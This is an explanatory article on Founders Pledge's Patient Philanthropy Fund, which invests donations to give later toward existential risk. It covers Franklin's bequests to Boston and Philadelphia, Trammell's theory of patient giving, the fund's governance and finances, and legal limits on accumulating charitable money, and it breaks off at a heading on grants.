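# The Patient Philanthropy Fund: investing donations now to spend later on existential risk

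## What the fund is, and earlier attempts to let charitable money grow

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021. The fund invests donations in the stock market and may leave them there for decades or centuries. Its Management Committee decides on grants and is tasked with spending the money when it can do most to protect humanity's long-term future. The fund has no set spending date, and its donors may well die before most of the money is spent. Many other foundations also outlive their founders, but most make grants every year.

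A donor with $1,000 for charity can give it now, or invest it and give the proceeds later. Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money for a long time, possibly beyond the donor's life, in order to do more good with it later. Founders Pledge calls this "investing to give", a term it uses for waits of any length, including a decade. The attraction is compound growth, in which each year's return earns further returns in later years. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes $1,050 after one year, $1,102.50 after two, and 1,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about $131,500, after a hundred. After two hundred years it is about $17 million. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020) used that figure to introduce podcast listeners to Philip Trammell, the economist who worked out much of the theory behind waiting to give.

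Whether the larger sum later is worth more than the smaller one now depends on the donor's discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person counts future benefits for less, for any reason. At 2% a year, a benefit a century away counts for about a seventh as much as the same benefit today. Some people discount out of pure time preference, which means they value a benefit less only because it comes later. This is hard to reconcile with longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists worry especially about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, and a donor who wants to reduce it may see no reason to care less about people because they will live later.

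Even that donor has to discount for the chance that the money is never spent as intended. Taxation, seizure, lawsuits or theft may take it (expropriation), or the institution or its managers may gradually depart from the donors' purpose (value drift). Earlier attempts to let charitable money grow provide some evidence of how large these risks are.

### Franklin's two thousand pounds

In 1784 a French mathematician, Charles-Joseph Mathon de la Cour, parodied *Poor Richard's Almanack*, the yearbook that had made Benjamin Franklin famous. According to the summary of Founders Pledge's study of investing to give, Mathon de la Cour joked that Franklin would favour investing money for hundreds of years and then spending it on utopian projects. Franklin thanked him for the suggestion and followed it by leaving £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia.

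Franklin also wanted to give other young tradesmen the kind of help he had received himself. In the *Codicil to his Will* of June 1789, he recalled that two friends in Philadelphia had lent him the money to set up as a printer. Each city was to lend its £1,000 at 5% interest, in sums of £15 to £60, to married craftsmen under 25 who had served an apprenticeship and could find two citizens to guarantee the loan. Borrowers would repay a tenth of the principal each year, and the managers would lend the repayments out again.

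Franklin calculated that each fund would hold £131,000 after a hundred years. The managers were then to spend £100,000 on public works such as bridges, aqueducts and baths, and keep lending the remaining £31,000 for a second century. He expected each fund to hold £4,061,000 by the end, to be divided between the city and its state. This total is exactly 131 times £31,000, so he evidently used the same rounded multiplier for both centuries. If he had forbidden the payout after the first century, the same arithmetic would have given more than £17 million.

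Franklin's codicil called for lending to begin within a year of his death and set aside most of the first century's growth for spending at the centenary. This contradicts Founders Pledge's summary, which says the money was to be spent only "a full 200 years after his death". Franklin did clearly choose to give later in one case. An earlier version of his will left £2,000 to make the Schuylkill River navigable, but he cancelled the gift because he doubted the work would start for many years. He instead recommended the river as a use for the £100,000 that Philadelphia was to spend a century later.

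By 1990 Boston held about $5 million and Philadelphia $2.3 million, according to Founders Pledge; Butterfield (1990), in *Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble*, reported $4.5 million and $2 million at the time. Franklin had forecast about $18 million for each city, converted at the exchange rate of his day, so Boston reached roughly a quarter of the target and Philadelphia about an eighth. The growth in buying power is harder to estimate. A historian told Butterfield that £2,000 in 1790 might have bought what $1 million bought in 1990, while Schwartz (2009), in *Ben Franklin’s Gift that Keeps on Giving*, valued each £1,000 at only about $100,000 in 2008 dollars.

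### Why the two cities drew apart

The two bequests come close to a controlled experiment, because different managers received the same sum on the same terms in the same year. Records from the 1830s show where their results diverged. A committee of Philadelphia's Common Council reported in 1837, in a text reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Philadelphia and Boston During the Early Times*, that 112 borrowers held the city's fund. Nineteen of them had repaid neither principal nor interest, though some of their accounts had been open for 34 years, and 58 bonds were perhaps too old to enforce. The committee saw no hope of recovering all the debts, and even full repayment would have brought the fund to only $23,627, rather than the $39,833 that compound interest should have produced.

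Boston's treasurer, William Minot, had counted about $24,300 a few months earlier, so the two cities were almost level on paper. But Boston had nearly all of its money on deposit with the Massachusetts Hospital Life Insurance Company, earning about 5⅓% a year, while Philadelphia held bad bonds. Minot admitted that nobody had taken much care over growth until about twenty years before. Boston's fund did grow more slowly at first, by about 3.8% a year from 1791 to 1836. From 1836 to the start of 1894, when it held $431,396, it grew by about 5.2% a year, slightly faster than Franklin had planned. Philadelphia had only about $100,000 in 1890, or growth of 3.2% a year over the century. Most of the difference between the cities came from a gap of one or two percentage points a year, compounded over time.

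Boston's fund grew best after its managers stopped using it as Franklin had asked. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960), less than 6% of the fund was out on loan to craftsmen by 1836 and less than 1% by 1866, and the managers made no such loans after 1886. Apprenticeship was dying out, and few people would guarantee the loans because so many guarantors had ended up paying the borrower's debt. Yenawine (1995), in *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue*, a history dissertation on the two trusts, severely criticises the managers in both cities for undervaluing Franklin's idea that lending to industrious individuals would build a strong community. He concludes that the trusts demonstrated frugality but failed to promote industry. It is hard to blame the managers for all of that, because factories had displaced the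 craftsmen whom Franklin's 1789 rules were meant to help.

The insurance company seems to explain Boston's lead better than politics, the other common explanation. Carosa (2017), in *The Tale of Two Trusts*, reports that a Boston banker credited the lead to "keeping the politicians out", and Philadelphia's city councils did run that city's fund until an 1869 reform. According to the Board of City Trusts, the reform followed complaints that rapid changes of government made steady stewardship impossible. But aldermen also sat among Boston's managers for most of the nineteenth century, and the insurance company left them little to manage.

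Franklin's descendants sued for the money in both cities in 1890 and lost, but the case delayed Boston's centenary payout. In 1894 the managers released $329,300, which, with accumulated income and a matching gift from the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie, paid for a technical school. In 1958 Massachusetts passed a law to end the trust early and give the school the remaining money, subject to the court's approval. The court refused, finding that Franklin had meant to make gifts to later generations as well as loans to tradesmen, and that his purpose remained valid even if the loans had become impossible. The school received the money in 1994, after the trust's term ended.

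### Other endowments, and a dispute about survival

In 1936 the millionaire Jonathan Holdeen tried a more extreme plan, putting $2.8 million into a series of trusts, some of them meant to run for up to 1,000 years. Mental Floss, in *How a 200-Year-Old Gift From Benjamin Franklin Made Boston and Philadelphia…*, gives the projected value of Pennsylvania's share alone as $424 trillion. Courts ended the compounding by making the trusts pay out their income yearly. The industrialist Jacob Schoellkopf imitated Franklin on a more modest scale in 1928, setting up a $100,000 trust for Buffalo, New York. Its terms require all income to be reinvested until 2028, with half the fund paid out then and every fifty years afterward. Carosa, in *The True Legacy of Ben Franklin’s Last Will and Testament* (2017), reports that the trust grew 285% in the 1950s, against 75% for Boston's Franklin fund.

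Some charities have lasted far longer, such as ScotsCare in London, which marked its 400th year in 2011. But new donors can keep a charity going, so an old charity isn't necessarily an old investment. A more relevant precedent is the waqf, an Islamic endowment whose founder gives property permanently so that its income supports a mosque, a school or a hospital. Founders set up great numbers of waqfs over many centuries, but few survive.

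The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks this history is enough to rule out very long-term funds. He starts with an estimate that 99% of organisations die within a century and adds the examples of the waqfs, the temples of Greece and Rome, and the Buddhist monasteries of India. Trammell replied that many of these institutions may not have been meant to last forever, and that their failures were not independent of one another. Branwen also worries that large fortunes attract predators, but Trammell argued that this counts against waiting only if the risk rises with a fortune's size, which he doubted.

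Counting failed endowments can understate the odds of survival, because the failures may not be independent. Suppose a region has about a 0.5% chance of being conquered each year, and the conqueror takes every endowment there. A single endowment then has a 0.7% chance, or about one in 150, of lasting a thousand years. If it were split into a billion endowments of one dollar each, one conquest would still take them all. A historian who counted a billion failures and no survivors would put the odds of survival below one in a billion, when the true figure is about one in 150.

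Branwen still disagreed, answering that temples and monasteries were plainly meant to be eternal and that Islamic law did not even allow a temporary waqf. Real waqfs had separate managers, tasks and property, he said, so correlation might widen the margin of error, but "the percentage is what it is". As an example of failure without conquest, he cited the estate of Wellington Burt, whose trustees turned the equivalent of about $400 million into about $100 million over almost a century of American growth. Trammell replied that he had never claimed the waqfs were split in this way, only that any number of linked closures is compatible with a low yearly risk.

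Trammell is right that a thousand endowments lost to one invasion are closer to one observation than to a thousand. But Branwen's cases come from several civilisations, so they include many separate disasters, and a donor whose fund is wiped out loses the money however many other funds are lost with it. The decision depends on the yearly risk. A 99% death rate per century is about 4.5% a year, which nearly cancels a 5% return. After a century, $1,000 has a 1% chance of having become $131,500, for an average of $1,315. At the 0.5% a year in Trammell's illustration, the chance of lasting the century is about 61% and the average is close to $80,000. Neither rate is a good estimate for a modern charitable fund, because Branwen's covers businesses as well as charities and Trammell picked his to make a point about probability.

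### When the last donor dies

A fund can outlast its donors and stop serving them. The best measurement of this is in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead* (2021), by the law professor Brian Galle. He studied American private foundations using a directory that recorded whether each foundation's donors were still alive. The main analysis covers more than 6,000 foundations between 1960 and 1998. Galle looked at how a foundation's spending changed when it went from one living donor to none, because old and young foundations differ in too many ways for a plain comparison to prove much. The timing of a death is close to random, and a foundation's size, mission and staff seldom change overnight, so a sudden shift in spending probably comes from the loss of the donor's oversight.

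When a foundation's last living donor died, overhead (the share of spending that goes on administration) rose by about 12%, or some two percentage points from an average of 16.5%. Payout (the share of assets spent each year) fell by about 7%, or 0.6 points from an average of 9.1%. As a check, Galle ran the same test on foundations going from two living donors to one and found no measurable change. In a smaller sample with better financial data, the overhead effect was almost twice as large, but the payout effect was no longer statistically significant.

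Galle reads both shifts as managers serving their own interests once nobody monitors them, and favours rules that make foundations spend sooner. A patient donor could accept the overhead finding but not be troubled by slower spending, which is what such a donor wants. The overhead effect is real but modest, and would not by itself undo a century of compounding. Galle also suspects that the same loss of control extends to the choice of causes, which his data do not measure. That would be a more serious problem for a fund devoted to existential risk.

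These examples can't be used to estimate how often such funds survive. Franklin's trusts are well known because he was famous, and Holdeen's because the sums were absurd, but a small endowment that a town council quietly spent in 1850 has left little trace. A search for old funds therefore turns up too many survivors, along with a few spectacular failures. A fair estimate would have to start with a list of funds made when they were founded and follow every one. Philadelphia could supply a short list, since donors left the city 26 funds in trust between 1739 and the 1860s, including Franklin's.

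## The economic case for waiting: Trammell's theory and the Founders Pledge study, 2019 to 2021

Even if a fund survives for a century, waiting is worthwhile only if the money does more good then than it would have done at the start. By 2019 Philip Trammell was working on this problem at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that studies how to do the most good. Earlier writers had mostly asked whether to wait a decade before giving to the world's poor, but Trammell asked whether a donor should wait longer than a lifetime. He argued that investors earn a return for waiting, and that other donors tend to spend sooner than a patient donor would like.

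### Why markets reward waiting

Most people have some pure time preference and care less about their descendants than about themselves, so they lend or invest only if they get something extra for waiting. In an example Trammell gave Wiblin and colleagues, investments return 6% a year, while the cost of making someone better off by a fixed amount rises by 4% a year as people grow richer. Ordinary investors accept this because they discount their own future welfare by about 2% a year. A donor who doesn't discount future welfare can do about 2% more good for each year of waiting, or nearly seven times as much after a century. The money would grow 339-fold in that time, but the rising cost of helping people would cancel most of the growth.

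Trammell illustrates the point with land. A 100-year lease costs about 90% as much as the freehold, which is permanent ownership. Someone who buys the freehold and sells a 100-year lease on it therefore pays about 10% of the freehold price for the use of the land from year 100 onward. If the same ratio held for the next century, the use of the land from year 200 onward would cost about 1% of the freehold price.

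Home sales in Britain and Singapore are roughly consistent with this, since 100-year leases there have sold for 10% to 15% less than comparable freeholds. But these prices discount the far future less than stock market returns would suggest. If ownership after year 100 makes up 10% of a freehold's price, that implies returns exceed rent growth by about 2.3 percentage points a year. With a gap of five points, the share would be below 1%. Part of the gap also compensates investors for risk, which is separate from impatience.

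A common objection to waiting is that some poor regions grow faster than the stock market, so a gift might compound faster in a poor household than in an index fund. Trammell replied that such growth ends once a region has caught up. He then considered the case least favorable to waiting, in which poverty disappears and the only people left to help are typical investors in rich countries. After 279 years of 2% annual growth, those investors would be 250 times richer than today's, but a fund earning 4.4% a year would be 165,000 times larger. By his estimate, giving them the money would do slightly more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. The estimate assumes that more money still improves the lives of people that rich, and Trammell offered it only as a limiting case.

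### How much to spend each year

A donor who never stops waiting helps nobody, so the theory also needs a rule for spending. Suppose a single donor funds a cause alone. To do the most good over time, the donor should spend this share of the fund each year:

(rη − r + δ) / η

Here r is the yearly return, δ is the discount rate, and η is how fast extra spending loses value. At η = 1, doubling a year's spending halves the value of the next dollar. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces the rule to economist Frank Ramsey's 1928 work and credits Trammell with this version.

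At η = 1 the return cancels out, and the share to spend each year equals the discount rate, δ. A donor who discounts at 0.2% a year would spend $2,000 of every million, while one who discounts at 2% would spend $20,000. American foundations must generally pay out at least 5% a year, which is 25 times what the more patient donor would choose.

The share to spend each year depends heavily on η. With a 5% return and a 0.2% discount rate, it is 0.2% when η is 1 and 2.6% when η is 2. When η is 0.5, the formula gives a negative number, and no best schedule exists because waiting another year always looks better.

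### When someone else pays first

Most causes have more than one funder. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models funders who care about the same public good (something that benefits everyone, whoever pays for it) but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything early on and the patient funder pays for everything later. The patient funder waits because they think the early years already get too much, and the impatient funder doesn't save because the patient funder will cover the later years.

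Two conditions fix the date of the handover. The impatient funder must have spent its whole budget by then, and total spending must not jump at that moment, or one of the funders would gain by moving money across the date. If η = 1 and both funders commit to a schedule at the start, the patient funder waits T years:

T = (1/δᵢ) × ln(1 + Bᵢδᵢ / (Bₚδₚ))

B is a funder's budget, ln is the natural logarithm, and i and p mark the impatient and patient funders. Suppose the impatient funder discounts at 2% a year and the patient one at 0.2%. With equal budgets, the patient funder waits about 120 years. If it has 1% of the total money, it waits about 345 years. These waits are very sensitive to risk. Adding a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe that ends everything raises both discount rates by one percentage point and cuts the waits to about 42 and 184 years.

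The smaller a patient funder's share of the money, the more it gains from waiting. If it has 1% of the money, under the original discount rates, a dollar it invests and spends at the handover does about 500 times as much good, by its own valuation, as a dollar it spends today. With equal budgets, the invested dollar does about nine times as much good. Trammell finds more generally that the relative gain from acting patiently typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share shrinks towards zero.

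The impatient funder does better if it can commit first, because it can then spend faster and run out sooner, which forces the patient funder to step in earlier. In the illustration, this shortens the patient funder's wait from 120 years to about 81 with equal budgets, and from 345 to about 300 when the patient funder has 1%.

Fixed schedules also leave too little money for the years around the handover. Both funders would gain if each moved some of its spending there, but neither does so alone because the benefit would go to the other. If they can respond to each other over time, each can punish the other for breaking an agreement to move spending, which makes an efficient outcome possible. Many inefficient outcomes are also possible, and the impatient funder keeps some of its advantage.

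The patient funder can also pay other funders to spend later. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, found that it often does best to invest everything until it can afford these subsidies, which bring total spending onto the schedule it prefers. He concluded that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

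For a cause as broad as human welfare, this could mean investing until the fund owns a large share of the world's wealth. Howie Lempel, one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether a group with narrow values might control much of the world this way. Trammell agreed that it might, and said this was a reason for people with all kinds of values to think about saving.

The 2021 model makes some strong assumptions. Each funder has a fixed budget and decides only when to spend it, so nobody gives more because another donor set an example. Spending produces a smooth flow of benefit that depends only on the total spent at that moment. This describes yearly spending on poverty reasonably well, but it fits existential risk less well. A grant that permanently lowers the risk of extinction helps in every later year, but it does no good if it arrives after the catastrophe. The 2020 paper is more flexible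 because it lets costs, returns and discount rates change over time, but a donor still has to estimate how.

### Mary's million dollars

Founders Pledge was considering its own fund by January 2020. Its call for advice, *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, listed Trammell's point about impatience alongside two other possible advantages of waiting. Altruists might profit from risks that other investors pay to avoid, and they would have more time to learn which gifts do the most good.

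The organisation then tried to put numbers on the choice. In Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020), a fictional member called Mary has $1 million and cares about people wherever and whenever they live. She can give the money now, or put it in stock market index funds for ten years and then give it to the best opportunity that Founders Pledge can find. Sjir Hoeijmakers of Founders Pledge shared the findings in October 2020. The study compares Mary's two options by multiplying three factors:

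impact of waiting ÷ impact of giving now = financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

The persistence factor accounts for the risks of expropriation and value drift. Founders Pledge found that it mattered least of the three factors, because a well-designed fund can reduce both risks. For example, the law can oblige the fund to spend its money on charity, and the fund can be legally separate from Founders Pledge. The risks also look smaller over a ten-year horizon than over the centuries Trammell had in mind.

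On average, Mary would do an estimated nine times as much good by waiting as by giving now. She has a 70% chance of doing more good by waiting. The 90% interval runs from 0.1 to about 40 times as much good, so she could easily lose most of her impact by waiting.

A few very good outcomes raise the average, because Mary can't lose more than her whole gift but could gain many times its value. The interval roughly fits a lognormal curve, a lopsided shape common when quantities multiply together, with a median of about 2 and an average of about 10. The best 5% of outcomes on that curve account for more than half of the average.

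Averages like this can be unstable. When Founders Pledge reran an early version of the model, from July 2020, the ten-year average ranged from 13 to 13,000. One critic pointed out that the early model drew its factors independently, so it included futures in which charitable funds had grown enormously but an extra dollar still did as much good as ever. Founders Pledge later considered links between the main factors and decided that they did not change the overall balance.

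Investment returns alone can't produce a ratio of nine. At 5% a year after inflation, $1 million becomes about $1.6 million in ten years. For the ratio to average nine, the best opportunities at the end of the decade would have to be more than five times as good as today's. In the model, waiting usually does more good than giving now because of financial growth, but its ninefold advantage on average is so large because of better opportunities.

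For donors who want to help people alive today, Founders Pledge estimated an average ratio of 2.1 and a 50% chance that waiting does more good than giving now. For reducing animal suffering in the near term, the figures were 4.2 and 60%. Founders Pledge thinks the ratio for people alive today is lower mainly because researchers have studied global health and poverty for a long time and have less left to discover.

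### Learning while the money grows

The study's large ratio depends on exogenous learning, which is progress in knowing how to do good that happens whether or not the donor gives now. Examples include other people's experiments and new academic research. If Mary funded the research herself, that progress would be a reason to give now.

Founders Pledge estimated this progress partly by surveying experts on what would make the best opportunities better or worse over ten years. Most expected exogenous learning to improve them the most, and to outweigh opposing forces such as more donors competing for the same projects. Many saw a meaningful chance that learning would make the best opportunities more than ten times as cost-effective. Founders Pledge acknowledged that the experts disagreed and that the survey's method and sample had important limitations. It also thought new funding could plausibly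 outweigh learning and make the best opportunities worse. Forecasts of future discoveries are hard to test, and experts may overestimate how much their own field will learn.

History only partly supports the forecast. In the podcast, Trammell argued that most people would prefer a fortune to be spent by a thoughtful modern donor rather than by a donor of several centuries ago. Lempel answered that a philanthropist in the 1950s, 60s or 70s could have worked on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox. Trammell agreed there were arguments on both sides. Smallpox especially weakens the case for waiting, because a donor who kept the money until today would have missed the chance to help end the disease.

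A reader of the study asked why a donor who expects valuable discoveries shouldn't pay to make them happen sooner. Hoeijmakers (2020), in *Investing to Give*, agreed that the case for funding such research now was strong, but gave several reasons waiting could still be better. Some discoveries have to come before others. Other funders might pay for the research anyway, with money that would otherwise have done less good. A young field also needs time to train researchers, so extra money soon buys less.

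Waiting has another advantage, which the ten-year model leaves out. Donors who invest can still give next year, but they can't take back money they have already given. This option value means that even with a ratio below 1, waiting five years or fifty might still beat giving now. Waiting also allows a strategy called "watch then pounce", which Founders Pledge credits to a 2019 paper by the philosopher William MacAskill. The donor invests through ordinary years and spends heavily when an unusually good opportunity appears. If such an opportunity has a 5% chance of appearing each year, a fund that can wait thirty years has a 79% chance of seeing at least one.

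The managers still have to recognise the right moment to spend. In March 2020 Trammell thought patient donors should probably not spend on COVID-19, because he expected most of the damage to fall within a few years, and governments and impatient donors were already willing to spend on it. He advised patient donors to wait for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, or until they were rich enough to do more about the next pandemic.

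### Gifts that work like investments

Mary's choice leaves out gifts that mainly build up money or people for later use, such as paying to persuade others with similar values to invest and give later. Such a gift is itself a way of waiting, so counting it as giving now would blur the difference between her two options. But it may be the best alternative to an index fund. Founders Pledge accepted that these gifts could in principle match or beat financial returns even over long periods, because they benefit from exogenous learning just as financial investments do.

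Cotton-Barratt (2020) went further in *"Patient vs urgent longtermism" has little direct bearing on giving now*, arguing that most longtermist giving already works this way because it pays for research, books, careers and community-building that should bring in more people and money later. In his view, longtermism had "vastly outperformed the stock market" over the previous twenty years in the resources it had gathered. He leaned towards patient donors giving now, but did not think this judgement was robust. For global poverty, he tentatively accepted Trammell's argument for saving.

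Longtermism's fast growth in the past is weak evidence of what the next grant will achieve. The movement started from almost nothing, and few people would be calculating its returns if it had failed. Max Daniel, replying to Cotton-Barratt, added that no movement can grow faster than the world forever. Funding it earlier may only bring its period of fast growth forward, while an investor who waits earns market returns in the meantime.

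Daniel then explained why this reply doesn't always work. A poor family given cash might buy an iron roof and earn a high return on it, but the gains soon spread to roof sellers and toolmakers, who have no reason to spend them on the donor's cause. New longtermists, by contrast, can invest in the stock market themselves once their movement stops growing quickly, so the original gift can keep earning returns for the cause.

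But Daniel thought that few gifts fully meet this condition. The new resources must be free to move between causes, and the people who control them must spend them at least as well as the donor would have done later. An AI safety researcher who would never switch to another field counts for less, as does a recruit who wants to spend everything at once. Trammell similarly worried about recruits who "just do it all next year". He also noted that the easiest people to recruit might have done much the same good anyway.

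Hoeijmakers also drew the boundary narrowly. Many gifts have knock-on effects, and the study's model covers most of them, excluding only those whose gains someone can later redirect to whatever then looks best. It covers a gift that saves a girl from malaria, for example, because she may go on to do a great deal of good, but nobody can move that benefit to a better cause in ten years.

The study did not settle whether these gifts beat the stock market, and Founders Pledge did not claim with confidence that investing beats giving now. It advised members with long-term aims to consider investing as part of their giving. The advice applied less to donors with more than $100 million, whose choices could noticeably change how much money good projects receive in a given year. Founders Pledge expected a fund of limited size to capture most of the value of "watch then pounce". It considered the findings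 a strong argument for setting up such a fund and tentatively planned to launch one in 2021.

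## The fund from its launch to 2026: control, money and grants

Founders Pledge launched the fund on schedule on 27 October 2021, after nearly two years of preparation. Hoeijmakers announced the launch in *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* (2021). The work had begun in January 2020 with *Long-term investment fund at Founders Pledge*, which gave the project the working title "Legacy Fund". It proposed that the managers invest donations by default and spend them only when there was a strong case that a grant would be better than further investment. That case might come from a sharp rise in the risk of losing the money, changes in law or markets that made investing much less attractive, or an extraordinary opportunity that nobody else would fund.

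The 2020 proposal also called for a purpose fixed in law but broad enough to accommodate new moral insights. The first draft of that purpose was "maximum benefit to all sentient beings, regardless of where or when they exist". The fund that opened has a narrower aim, to safeguard and improve humanity's long-term future. This limits value drift among later managers, but also limits their freedom to act on a real moral discovery that supports a different aim.

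The first $1 million came mostly from company founders. Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and four other founders among the donors. The fund also takes money from the public, and at launch donors in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands could deduct their gifts from tax.

### Who controls the money

The fund is a special trust inside Founders Pledge Ltd, the organisation's British charity. In English charity law, a special trust is property that a charity holds on separate terms for a particular purpose. Founders Pledge therefore can't use the money for its other causes, such as global health, and if it ran into debt, its creditors would generally have no claim on the trust. But the legal structure can't guarantee how a later generation will interpret the trust's purpose. For example, a future committee could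 give all the money to one university and argue that education safeguards humanity.

The Management Committee is the main protection against that. Its members are Trammell, Hoeijmakers, Max Daniel, the investor Luke Ding and Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto. The 2020 proposal relied on good first appointments and a solid succession process. The first appointments look careful, since Trammell developed the theory and Daniel had publicly criticised parts of the case. Succession is untested, because all four founding members were still on the committee in late 2026 and only Vivalt had joined them.

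The committee also has close ties to Founders Pledge. Ding sits on the charity's board, Hoeijmakers led the fund's creation while employed there, and its researchers have advised on grants. These ties probably do little harm while most of the donors are alive and can complain. Galle's finding that overhead rises after a foundation's last donor dies suggests that problems will be more likely once the fund's donors have died.

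Founders Pledge pays the fund's running costs until the fund becomes independent, so all the donated money goes into investments or grants. It can easily afford this. The British charity had an income of £245.8 million in 2024, more than 120 times what the fund held that year, according to the Charity Commission's *Financial history Founders Pledge Ltd*. The arrangement protects the fund from fees, which can do as much damage to compound growth as a poor investment. It also makes a fund meant to last for centuries depend on a young institution. The charity was registered in June 2015 and has had two previous names, according to the Charity Commission's *Founders Pledge Ltd* register entry.

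### The promise of independence

The plan has four phases. The first is to set up the fund with $1 million. The second is to make small grants and add committee members while the fund grows to $10 million, and the third is to widen its investments on the way to $100 million. In the fourth, the fund would leave Founders Pledge and become a separate charity, which would protect it if Founders Pledge closed or changed direction.

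Founders Pledge has described the last step in two ways. On its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, it promises that the fund will become independent "after 10 years or when the balance reaches $100m". The launch article and the discussion under the launch announcement add that the ten-year route requires at least $10 million. A fund with $9 million in October 2031 would therefore leave Founders Pledge under the first version but not the second. The longer version is probably the actual rule, since Founders Pledge repeated it in later articles and the page seems to be a shortened account.

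In the launch discussion, Founders Pledge explained how it chose the amounts. It thought that it could raise $1 million and that a fund of this size would make later donors comfortable giving $100,000 or more. A fund can buy stakes in private companies once it reaches around $10 million. At $100 million, the fund could reasonably cover its own costs and would be too great a responsibility for the Founders Pledge board.

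By that reasoning, a fund that left with only $10 million might struggle to support itself. If staff, audits and legal advice cost $200,000 a year, that would be 2% of a $10 million fund but only 0.2% of a $100 million one. Two percentage points a year is more than the gap between Boston's Franklin fund and Philadelphia's over their first century.

### Three million dollars

The money is invested in the Vanguard FTSE Global All Cap Index Fund, a low-fee fund that holds shares in companies around the world. This limits the losses if one company or country does badly. It does not protect against seizure or lawsuits, because one charity in one country owns the whole investment and could lose all of it through a single hostile law or ruling.

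Founders Pledge made the first investment in February 2022. The fund held about £1.99 million ($2.58 million) in November 2024, according to Founders Pledge's *What the Patient Philanthropy Fund has achieved in its first three years* (2024). Donors had given £1.52 million of this, and the other £470,000 was investment gain.

By late November 2026 the fund's page showed a total of $3,249,320 (£2,406,904), without separating gifts from returns. In pounds, the fund had grown by about 21%, or roughly £420,000, in two years. The more its shares rose, the less of this increase came from new gifts. A strong stock market can easily produce growth of 10% a year, so donors have probably added little since 2024.

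The $10 million target looks distant. Founders Pledge uses 7% a year as the long-run average return on American shares after inflation. At that rate, the fund's $3.25 million would grow to about $4.5 million by October 2031. Reaching $10 million by then would take growth of about 26% a year, including new gifts. If investments return 7%, donors would have to add around $930,000 a year, nearly as much as they gave in the three years after the first million. To reach $100 million by the same date, the fund would have to double every year.

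In its 2024 review, Founders Pledge hoped the fund would reach $10 million "within the next couple of years". Two years later the fund had about a third of that. The review opens with the prospect of multiplying a gift by 750,000, which is roughly what 7% a year produces over two centuries. Missing the target in 2031 would hardly affect the return over that period, but a fund below the minimum would stay under Founders Pledge's control.

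The fund has also lost one of its public endorsements. Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to give at least 10% of their income, used to recommend the fund because Founders Pledge managed it. It now recommends only programs backed by evaluators that its own researchers have investigated and chosen to rely on. The fund is therefore no longer recommended, according to Giving What We Can's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page, though people can still donate to it through the site. The change followed from this general rule, not from a judgment about waiting to give. A personal falling-out also seems unlikely, since Hoeijmakers was Giving What We Can's chief executive by 2024.

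### What the law allows

According to Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, the philosopher David Thorstad says that patient philanthropy is illegal in most Western democracies. Bouchard cites no statute and seems to regard England as an exception. *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism*, another account of Thorstad's views, instead reports his point that some governments restricted the creation of foundations in the nineteenth century because the public could not hold them to account. It also reports his warning that foundations with no end date can build up power for decades. These are reasons to limit delayed giving, but they don't establish that the law forbids it today.

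In England, the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009 removed the restrictions on saving up income for most private trusts but kept one for charitable trusts. A charitable trust's power to add income to its capital normally ends after 21 years, unless the trust's terms tie the period to a donor's death, or a court or the Charity Commission has provided otherwise. The Commission also expects charities to spend income within a reasonable time unless they have the power, and a good reason, to keep it.

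These rules apply to income, such as dividends, and not to rises in share prices. Money that donors give as endowment counts as capital, which trustees may keep invested. If the 21-year limit applies to the Patient Philanthropy Fund, the fund would have to start spending its dividends in the early 2040s but could leave the shares to grow. It could still invest for the long term, but its money would grow much less. For example, if dividends made up two percentage points of a 7% annual return, spending them would slow growth to 5%, and over a century money would multiply about 130-fold instead of about 870-fold.

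American law is stricter for private foundations because of the 5% payout rule. Mintz and Hagle note in an article for the MacArthur Foundation that crises regularly revive calls for foundations to spend more than this minimum. According to Fortune's *Philanthropy's best kept secret* (2026), MacArthur raised its payout to 6% in 2025, which made news because so few large foundations had done the same. A foundation that earns 7% and pays out 5% grows by about 2% a year, or roughly sevenfold in a century. It can last indefinitely, but it can't follow Trammell's advice to invest nearly everything.

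An American donor can avoid the rule by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction and a say in later grants. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* notes that these accounts have no yearly payout requirement. So waiting is legal in Britain and the United States, although both countries restrict some ways of doing it.

In June 2021, four months before the Patient Philanthropy Fund opened, senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts (ACE) Act, which would have limited how long donations could stay in donor-advised funds. According to the forum discussion *US bill limiting patient philanthropy*, donors who wanted their full tax benefit immediately would have had 15 years to distribute the money. They would have had 50 years if they waited to claim the full deduction until the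 money was paid out. Foundations could no longer have counted payments into donor-advised funds, or relatives' salaries and travel, toward their 5% annual payout requirement.

The bill did not become law, and even if it had, a determined donor could have continued to wait. One participant in the discussion suggested holding the money in an ordinary company, which would give up tax advantages but keep most of the compounding. A separate campaign to double the foundation payout to 10% for three years was a more serious threat. If Congress made such a rate permanent, payouts would exceed normal investment returns and gradually empty the endowments.

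Future law may therefore matter more than present law. Bouchard puts the chance that even countries like England would outlaw the practice at about 100% if patient foundations grew as large as simple extrapolation implies. Bouchard calls this number a guess, but the Holdeen trusts support the general point, since courts stopped their compounding long before they became rich. A $3 million fund is unlikely to provoke hostility, but one that compounded for two centuries could well do so. Its best defence would be the freedom to spend early if its managers saw a hostile law coming, though this would not protect it from a sudden seizure.

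### Twelve thousand dollars in grants

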